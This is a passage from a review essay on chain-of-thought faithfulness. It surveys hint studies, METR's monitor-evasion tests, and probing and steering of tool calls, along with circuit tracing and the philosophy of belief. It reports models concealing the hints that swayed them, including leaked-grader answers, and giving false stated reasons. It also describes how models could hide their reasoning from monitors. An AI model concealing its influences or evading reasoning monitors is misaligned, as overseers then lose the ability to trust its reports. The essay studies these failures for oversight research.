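| Consistency | An earlier reply, presented as the model's own, gives that option |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the chosen option in ten worked examples and then marks that option in the question |
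| Metadata | Data tags around the question include an answer |
| Leaked grader | A piece of code shows which answer will pass |
| Unauthorised access | A message says the model has broken into the system and gives the answer |

A question counts only if the model picks an option other than the hinted one when it isn't given the hint. If it switches to the hinted option when given the hint, the researchers treat the hint as the cause. A second model then judges whether the trace mentions the hint and depends on it.

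Anthropic had said in documents accompanying several of its 2025 models that such tests no longer worked well because newer models rarely used the hints. Redwood found that newer Claude models follow hints less than older ones but still do so regularly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the visual pattern to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions. The leaked grader had a much larger effect on it, and the user's opinion had almost none.

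The newest GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following wrong hints, and they rarely disclosed the hints. But the judge had only summaries of their reasoning, so it may have marked hints as undisclosed when the full reasoning mentioned them. An automated research system did most of the work, following a human's design, and the person responsible for the work is about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

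All thirty models disclosed a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers decide that a model used a hint. They count a right hint as used only on questions the model first got wrong, but a model may get such a question right on a second attempt without help. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 52 of 198 GPQA questions wrongly, then got 16 of those 52 right when asked again with no hint. If a hint had been present, those 16 traces could have been mistaken for concealment.

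Chen and colleagues corrected for chance switches but assumed that these fall evenly on the wrong and right options, when they favour the right one. Redwood asked each question several times without the hint and removed any that the model ever got right. This reduced the median gap between wrong and right hints from 34 to 19 percentage points, but a gap remained in all thirty models. This may be because a model can give a respectable argument for a right answer but may have little to cite for a wrong one except the hint.

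### What the disclosure rates measure

Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When they trained models in settings that rewarded using hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 35.5% for consistency hints and 53.9% for sycophancy hints.

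These rates depend heavily on the judge, so the change from 25% to 89.9% does not show progress. When Redwood gave the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts to two judges, Claude 3 Opus found far less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8. The older judge's figure was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published. Redwood could not say which judge was right, or why DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints much less often than in the original study. Young likewise reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

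One of Redwood's examples shows why judges disagree. DeepSeek-R1 works through a question about contract law, settles on (B), and then remarks that the metadata also gives (B), "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus counted this as relying on the hint, while Opus 4.8 judged that the legal argument would have led to (B) anyway. Neither judge can know from the trace alone whether it would have, because testing that requires intervening on the argument, such as by resampling. Hint studies detect when a trace leaves out the hint, but they can miss an argument that had no effect on the answer, even when the trace mentions the hint.

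The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint influenced one of twelve open models. The hint appeared only in the reasoning trace in 55.4% of cases, nowhere in 11.8%, and only in the answer in almost none. Young interprets a similar gap as models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing it in the answer. That may read too much into the gap, since an answer is meant to explain the subject to a user, and metadata has little place there. Still, someone who sees only the answer will miss the hint's influence in most of these cases. The models in the earlier experiment that denied an instruction placed in their own traces were also explaining themselves in the answer.

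*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also examines cases where a misleading cue didn't change the answer, which made up 67 to 76% of the total. Many models failed to mention the cue in these cases too. That might matter to a reader who wants to know what was in the prompt. But a cue that didn't change the answer may not have caused it, so leaving it out isn't the kind of omission that hint studies are designed to find.

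These studies all build on work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They gave models tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard and added biasing features, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, and their explanations did not mention it. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The results are evidence that the written reasoning does not mention everything that influences the answer. They are weaker evidence that the bias bypassed the written reasoning, because a bias can also work by changing which facts the model writes down, as Macar and colleagues later found with hints.

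### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Models can give misleading reasons even without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. If this happens consistently, something other than the true sizes must be influencing the answers, perhaps a bias toward "yes". The test can show that the written reasoning omits a cause, but not which cause. It also doesn't show that the arguments had no effect on the answers, because the bias may have worked by changing the facts in them.

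The researchers also looked at mathematical solutions that reach the right answer through an illogical step presented as sound. To find out whether models recognise such steps, they had each model grade its own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 of its solutions that human reviewers had confirmed as illogical. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of making these errors. But the model also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, so it flagged most solutions whether or not reviewers had confirmed them as illogical. Even an accurate grader might notice an error on rereading that it missed while writing.

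### When a model has to write to reach the answer

The main reply to the hint studies is that their hints are too easy. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more sequential steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so its answer depends on the trace. It can use a remark such as "I think the answer is (B)" without writing anything about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the earlier failures came from tasks like these, where the trace could be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already computed. When a task required written reasoning, their models could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

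METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument at about the same time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. To rule out guessing, it used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4002. To check whether a model needed written reasoning to understand a clue, METR made it solve the clue without writing any reasoning first. It counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if the model's probability of solving it this way was at most 1%. All three clues copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were simple enough for the models to use without written reasoning.

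METR examined 21,272 traces with clues that required written reasoning and found only three in which the model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps of its reasoning. METR counted a trace as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. The hint studies require acknowledgement, and by that stricter standard the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

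A reasoning trace can contain the computation that produced an answer and still name a false cause. In one attempt to make models hide their reasoning, METR prompted a model to talk like a caveman who feels the answers from trees and stars. The model wrote out the calculation 56892 % 100 = 92 (the remainder after dividing by 100), then wrote that it had counted 92 stars. METR's main measure counts such a trace as faithful. That is sensible for finding out what the model computed, but a faithful rating doesn't show that the stated reason is true.

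METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge from the trace alone whether an answer came from a clue. It identified 99.3% of the cases where a clue had been used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did nearly as well on easy clues. These figures may be too favourable because models often ignored the clues, so METR had to tell them forcefully to use them, which made the traces unusual and probably easier to recognise. The comparison cases also used different, easier problems. METR expects simple influences, such as a candidate's background affecting how a model assesses their CV, to remain hard to detect.

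### Omissions in traces the model needs

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found such influences in traces that the model needed to answer correctly. In their main test, Qwen3-8B diagnoses thyroid conditions from patient records, choosing among ten diagnoses. The researchers delete one item from a record, such as the patient's sex, and compare how often the model reaches the correct diagnosis with and without that item. They keep only cases in which the model is correct less than 1% of the time when forced to answer without a trace, so the trace can't be a rationalisation of an answer the model had before it began to write.

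They estimate the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the item must have influenced:

R = [P(correct | item present) − P(correct | item absent)] / P(correct | item present)

In the stocking experiment, people chose the right-hand pair 40% of the time, and would have chosen it 25% of the time if position didn't matter. By the same calculation, R is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.40, or about 0.38, which is about 8 of the 21 people who chose that pair. If fewer than 8 of them mention position, some of the people it influenced have left it out.

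R averaged at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". In their traces, the models almost never presented either as a factor in the diagnosis. Models often restate the whole record before they start reasoning, so the researchers didn't count a bare mention as disclosure. They assumed that an item with this much effect is important enough to report, which seems reasonable for a diagnosis, though a doctor's notes might also omit it.

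The model might need a trace to make the diagnosis, but not for the patient's sex to influence it. For example, it could use the trace to interpret laboratory values and consider sex only when answering. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the item and found the commitment point in each. They then added the item to the prompt, kept the trace and its activations fixed, and made the model answer. For one group of patients, the direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

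This result is compatible with METR's. A model that has to find the length of a Latin phrase and add 4002 must spend several steps on the clue, and those steps appear in its written reasoning. A patient's sex, by contrast, can influence many steps that are about something else. The argument from necessary computation therefore covers the steps a model has to work out, but not everything that influences them. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning traces to become reliable when a model must devote enough consecutive steps to a factor, with exceptions such as models trained to hide their reasoning. They tested harmless tasks on models of at most 31 billion parameters, and have not measured how much dedicated reasoning a harmful action such as sabotage would need.

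## Experiments that read or change the model's internal activity

Bürger and colleagues chose diagnoses that their model could not make without a written trace. Many of an agent's choices are easier, and the model may already favor one option when it starts to write. The trace can't reveal this because it doesn't exist yet, but the activations might.

### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

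Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early signs of a tool call in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, each request comes with a list of tools, which may be empty, and the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. They built the second from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixing simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits.

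The researchers recorded whether the model called a tool, then trained probes on its activations at nine positions, starting just before the first word of reasoning. Each probe converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the model will call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a call above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

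Before the models had written anything, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The score fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 again by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that it fell because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It may instead have fallen because activations in the middle of a sentence mostly concern that sentence. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may still have changed a fair number of choices.

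Before the model writes the first word of its reasoning, its activations depend only on the prompt, so every run of the same prompt starts from the same activations. If an agent calls its tool in seven runs out of ten, the difference comes from the words drawn at random during each run. A probe that reads the activations before the reasoning starts can therefore detect how strongly a prompt inclines the model toward a call, but when a prompt has mixed outcomes, it can't detect whether a particular run will include the call.

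The probe may also be detecting something simpler than an inclination, such as an empty tool list. Anyone who saw that list could predict that the model was unlikely to call a tool. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt's text would test whether the activations contain more than this, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Pushing the model toward a call

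They did go beyond prediction by steering the models. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning over cases that ended in a call (μ₊) and over cases that did not (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward a call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. At α = 1, the push equals the gap between the two averages. The researchers used 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM on BFCL, where they used 10, 20 and 30, so the smallest push was four times the gap.

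Each figure in the table is the share of 100 cases in which the choice flipped at the strongest setting. GLM could not run without reasoning in this setup.

| | Calls prevented, with reasoning | Without | Calls induced, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
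| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

The paper's summary reports that the pushes flipped 7 to 79% of choices, although some of the weaker ones flipped only 2 or 3%. The direction of the push mattered, since no choices flipped when the researchers added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task.

This is good evidence that activity along v can change whether the model calls a tool. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to reason. The researchers computed v from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model read the prompt and wrote its output, including the tool call. To test the early state itself, they would have had to steer only at the last token of the prompt.

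The results for Qwen3-4B are also evidence against the idea that its reasoning only follows a decision already made. At the strongest setting, steering flipped more choices when the model reasoned than when it didn't, and more than twice as many on When2Call. If the reasoning played no part, switching it off should have made little difference. Steering may change what the model writes, which then changes the choice, or a longer output may give steering more tokens to act on.

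### "Play baby Shark"

In one case the user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes in its reasoning that it cannot play audio, and it declines. The probe had put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. With steering at α = 12, the model again writes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then adds, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and calls the tool with that value.

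Steering the model away from a tool call produced a different kind of argument. The model normally searches at once when given a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Under steering, it wrote about whether the search needed a state as well as a city, produced nearly three times as much text, and replied with a request for more details. Steering did not always change the choice. Given a question about the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model wrote at length about whether the tool accepted states, then made the same call as without steering.

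Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as judges and sorted the changes into six categories. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category in 58 cases. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it had noted an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering prevented a call, the judges agreed in 27 cases, most of which showed extra hesitation and no invented facts. The researchers told the judges which response they had steered and in which direction, which may have influenced the judges' choices.

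Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the reasoning in the flipped cases as rationalisation. The volume example resembles Gazzaniga's patient, who explained the shovel without knowing about the snow. But the patient spoke after he had pointed, whereas the model wrote its argument before it made the call. The steering may therefore have produced the call by making the model write the bad argument. Pasting the steered trace into an unsteered model would test this. If that model also set the volume to 100, the words alone would be enough to produce the call.

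### Choices that become readable late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern. Its model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak, for example to correct a mistake or supply a missing fact. Silence is the right choice about 87% of the time.

They did compare their probes with a classifier that saw only the text. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664 and the text classifier 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 only at the end. When they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, they found a modest early signal, but it was much weaker than the signal after the reasoning.

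The activations from before the reasoning did contain information about what kind of help the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition. A separate probe identified the right kind out of five about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, it was right only a third of the time. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model first registers what kind of situation it is in and then works out what to do.

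They also trained a version of the model to output its decision directly, and a probe could read that decision from the prompt's activations almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997. This result can't be attributed simply to switching off the reasoning, because the training also changed the model. With its reasoning switched off, the original model hardly discriminated between cases, and it spoke in 98.9% of those where it should have stayed silent.

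Probes can't show whether the reasoning caused the decision, so Mendi and Bent also edited the reasoning. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and using neutral filler of matching length instead changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of removing reasoning therefore comes from disrupting the format, which pushes the model back toward speaking every time. But the content of the reasoning had some influence, since the first half of the real reasoning kept more decisions unchanged than filler did.

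*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in a single model. It distinguishes needless calls, where no available tool fits the request, from missed calls, where the model fails to use a tool it needs. With reasoning off, probes on the prompt's activations detected both mistakes well in six models, with AUROCs of about 0.90 or higher.

With reasoning on, the two mistakes became detectable at different points. The researchers also used average precision, which is higher when a probe finds the real cases with fewer false alarms. For needless calls by Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. For missed calls it rose by only 0.12, to 0.948, so the signs of a missed call were mostly present before the model began to write.

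Their method makes early signals easier to find, because they ran each prompt eight times and kept only the prompts where all eight runs were correct or all eight made the mistake. This avoids giving conflicting labels to identical activations, but it removes the prompts where the reasoning could most easily change the choice.

Ke and colleagues also found that the best neurons for reading a model's choice may not be useful for changing it. Their probes did about as well with randomly chosen sets of neurons as with carefully selected ones, because the information was spread widely. Steering the neurons that the probe weighted most had no more effect than steering control neurons. When they chose neurons by how much they contributed to the model's internal computation, steering cut Qwen3-4B's calls to nonexistent tools from 53.4% to 11.4%, compared with 58.0% when they steered in a matched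 random direction.

### Whether the probe reads the choice or the next word

When a model weighs several options in writing, its activations just before it names an option must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe could detect that information and appear to have found a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the option the model would mention next and one to predict its final answer.

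The experiment used made-up puzzles with several candidate answers. Probes made predictions from the model's internal activity at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for which candidate the model would mention next was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, the probe could not yet predict that answer, but one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time.

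The researchers also copied activations from the position before one candidate's name to the position before another's. The model then wrote the name that had followed the copied activations 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the activations came from a random position. Yet its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This experiment, which they call exploratory, shows that one can change what a model is about to write without changing what it concludes, though the final answer may sometimes depend on such activity.

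On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the order reversed. Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to read than the option it would mention next, and the probe could often read that answer before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe usually gave the model's wrong answer and seldom the correct one, so the probe wasn't simply solving the question. The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the probe and the positions, and Han and colleagues could not establish which of these differences caused the reversal.

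None of these tasks involved tools, but the results matter more for some findings in the tool studies than for others. A probe that works before any reasoning can't be detecting the tool's name in the text, because the model won't write it until hundreds of tokens later. Late readings are more open to doubt, because by the end of its reasoning a model has usually written something like "I should stay silent", and a probe may be detecting that sentence. The late signal in *Why2Speak* therefore doesn't show when the model decided. The lack of an early signal is more informative, although a differently trained probe might have found one.

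### A tendency is not yet a decision

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument since 1983, when Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note where a fast clock hand was when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up about half a second before the movement, but people reported first feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before they moved. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary movement before the person is aware of wanting to act.

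Alfred Mele replied that the early activity could be an urge, or preparation for a movement that the person might still not make, rather than a decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed how the build-up could appear without an early decision. If a movement starts when randomly fluctuating activity crosses a threshold, averaging the recordings backward from each movement will show a gradual rise, because the activity has to rise shortly before it crosses. The decision would then more plausibly be the threshold crossing, which comes late.

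The studies of language models avoid part of this problem. Researchers who align recordings to movements leave out the occasions when activity rose but no movement followed, while Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on cases both with and without a call. They could also steer the model, and anyone can rerun a prompt from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person. But Mele's distinction also applies to their results. If a teacher correctly predicts which exam questions a pupil will get right before the pupil has answered any, the prediction shows that something about the pupil already favours those answers.

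The results fit together fairly well if we treat the early signal as a tendency. Some prompts nearly determine what the model will do. A model given a weather question and a weather tool has little left to work out, so its activations can indicate the tool call in advance. The prompts in *Why2Speak* determine much less, at least for a model that can hardly do the task without reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) supports this explanation with five small models on four kinds of question. Probes on the models' activations from before the written reasoning predicted their answers to questions about anachronisms with AUROCs of 0.988 or higher, but the AUROCs for logical deduction ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. The models also did worst on logical deduction without written reasoning, and improved most on it with written reasoning.

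Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. The studies also differ in their models, in which cases they kept, and in whether they controlled for what can be predicted from the prompt's wording alone. The most useful test would use prompts on which an agent calls its tool about half the time. The early activations can't explain why runs of the same prompt differ, so researchers could look for the sentence where the runs diverge.

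### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

A model may also settle on an answer partway through its reasoning and keep writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this performative reasoning in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in the trace, they tried to identify the final answer with a probe, by stopping the model and making it answer, and by having another model read the text so far and say which answer, if any, it indicated.

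On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA, which has much harder science questions, all three started near chance. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace, with a difference of zero meaning that they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, the benchmarks contrasted less, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

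"Performative" suggests a show put on for an audience, which is more than the measurements establish. A textbook author also knows the answer before writing out the solution, without putting on a show. Passages where the model backtracked or had a sudden realisation appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot, so the models did not display uncertainty at random. Results were inconsistent on whether these passages and the shifts happened at the same moment.

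Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence at which the answer settles. They cut the trace after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence p in the answer it gave. The boundary is the sentence that raises confidence most:

i* = the sentence i with the largest value of pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence. Real traces often have one such large jump. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary fell 43 to 68% of the way through that model's traces, depending on the task, but only 13 to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's. The researchers had kept only traces in which reasoning clearly helped, so these were not questions that the model could answer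 immediately.

They call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, a philosophical term for something with causes but no effects. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to five in either direction and making the model answer again, but the results don't fully support the claim.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
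|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning matters more. But altering half the numbers after the boundary changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the model was still using the later text, or at least could still be misled by it.

Rechecking can be useful even when it changes nothing, just as it can be useful to check that a door is locked even though it usually is. Scalena and colleagues locate the boundary only once the trace is complete. If a check had overturned the answer, the biggest jump in confidence might well have come later, and the check would then have counted as reasoning before the boundary.

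Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had committed to the correct answer, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, in which the written reasoning continues while the internal estimate barely changes.

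The agreement figure can be misleading because the measure checks only whether the answer has appeared in the trace, which may contain many steps of genuine, necessary calculation before that point. The researchers say that the measure concerns timing and doesn't compare the full meaning of the text with the model's internal state. They also found that 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without what they call premature convergence, in which the model settles on the answer at least two steps before writing it. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models usually settle on the answer long before they write it.

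Their interventions are better evidence of whether the text affected the answer. Replacing the text of purely confabulated steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a purely confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. The cutting result is weaker evidence, because cutting at a step that comes after the answer has settled leaves more of the useful reasoning in place than cutting at a random step does.

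The last sentences before a tool call may therefore only repeat a choice the model has already made, like "Therefore, the answer is no" in Macar and colleagues' experiment with job applications. The early sentences may still have been necessary, and on the harder problems they often were.

### Plans and calculations inside the model

Probes find information that the researcher has decided to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead tried to trace the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach particular outputs. Their method, circuit tracing, approximates the model's computation with a large set of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It then maps which features influence which others on a given prompt. The researchers check the map by suppressing or adding features in the real model.

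Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

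This is stronger evidence of a plan than an early probe provides, because when the researchers changed the early activity, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. The plan never appeared in the text. But planning one line of verse is very different from deciding to call a tool after pages of reasoning.

The same study compared how the model added 36 and 59 with how it described doing so. Internally, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects likewise gave the explanation that anyone would find plausible.

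Circuit tracing has been slow, and Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they said, the maps captured only part of what happened. The successful cases show that a model can plan ahead and can misdescribe its own method, but not how often it does either.

### Whether a model treats an output as its own

Anscombe's pumper could answer "I was not aware I was doing that" about things he had not done intentionally. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether Claude models can make a similar distinction. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically said that it had been an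 accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations before the planted word. The model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it sometimes gave a reason for choosing it. Adding a vector for a different word did not have this effect. The text was the same in every version, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and not only on whether "bread" suited the conversation.

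That is more self-knowledge than one would expect from the arithmetic example. But the vector had not caused the model to say "bread", because Lindsey had written the word himself. The model accepted the word because something in its earlier activity matched it. Davidson's account requires that a state produce the action as well as match it, and here the model claimed an action that its "bread" state had not produced.

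## Whether beliefs, desires and intentions explain what language models do

In Lindsey's experiment, the added vector matched the word "bread", but a match with one word falls well short of a belief or an intention. People usually speak for reasons. Frankish points out in *What are large language models doing* (2024) that we ask questions because we want to know something and believe that the other person may know it. Davidson calls this kind of pairing of a desire and a belief a primary reason. Philosophers disagree about what a language model would need in order to have one. Some think it is enough that we can predict what the model does by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Others require a state inside the model that produces the behaviour.

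### Prediction as the test

Interpretationism, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define it, is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

The argument for explaining language models' actions by beliefs and desires is that people have long explained one another's behaviour this way without seeing inside anyone's head, so it would be odd to hold machines to a stricter standard. But this standard may be too lax, since we can also predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how accurate the predictions have to be, and on whether a simpler hypothesis would predict as well.

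Interpretationism by itself does not imply that beliefs cause actions, so beliefs may be no more than a useful description. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds a causal claim. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent is anything we can usefully predict by treating it as one, but objects that this seems to make agency depend on the observer. List treats successful explanation as evidence that the beliefs and desires are real, much as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity is real.

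A mental state then causes an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. By this test, List's intention to vote yes in a committee causes him to raise his arm, but the exact pattern of his brain activity does not, because he would still have raised his arm if the pattern had been slightly different.

This is a reply to Alvarez's dilemma, in which brain events seem to leave desires no causal role. The dilemma applies equally to a language model, whose activations determine the probability of every next token. A belief could still be the cause worth naming if the model's choice varied with the belief and not with the fine detail of the activations. But someone has to show that it does, and predicting the choice from the belief is not enough, since a barometer predicts storms without causing them.

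### States inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to examine a model's internals. Offering people bets is a good way to find out what they believe, but a model can't collect winnings. Researchers can, however, read and change every number in an open model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that marks claims as true or false, and they set four requirements for calling it belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

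| Requirement | What the representation has to be like |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know |
| Coherence | It gives opposite values to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and rewording a claim does not change its value |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, as an agent relies on a belief, when producing its output |

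A representation can meet one requirement for belief without being a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model believed a statement. The probes were right over 80% of the time on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly". The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth only in the original statements. Coherence is not enough either, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same consistency checks as a representation of "this is true".

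Under the requirement of use, a representation counts as a belief only if it helps cause what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher finds where the model represents the claim that umbrellas keep people dry and pushes that representation toward "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief. Real tests have been narrower. For example, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed the supposed truth values inside a model to see whether it became worse at judging statements true or false. Testing for belief in general is harder because a belief's effect depends on the agent's goals. For instance, true beliefs help both honest and deceptive agents, but the two say different things.

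Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even though it is trained to predict the next word. They say the common objection that a model only predicts the next word, and so can't really know anything, confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, and keeping track of the truth was one of the ways they managed it. This argument shows only that beliefs are possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers may find no representation that meets their requirements. In that case, they think talk of belief would not be very useful.

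In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions in each of the main philosophical theories of representation. They treat dispositions to act as a separate question, which is sensible because a system could represent a great deal about the world without having any desires.

### Plans and memories stored as sentences

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires. A language agent, as they use the term, is a system whose software keeps written records of what it has observed and what it plans, and feeds them back to a language model. Their main example is a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant had memories stored in English and made a plan for the day. One planned a Valentine's Day party and invited others.

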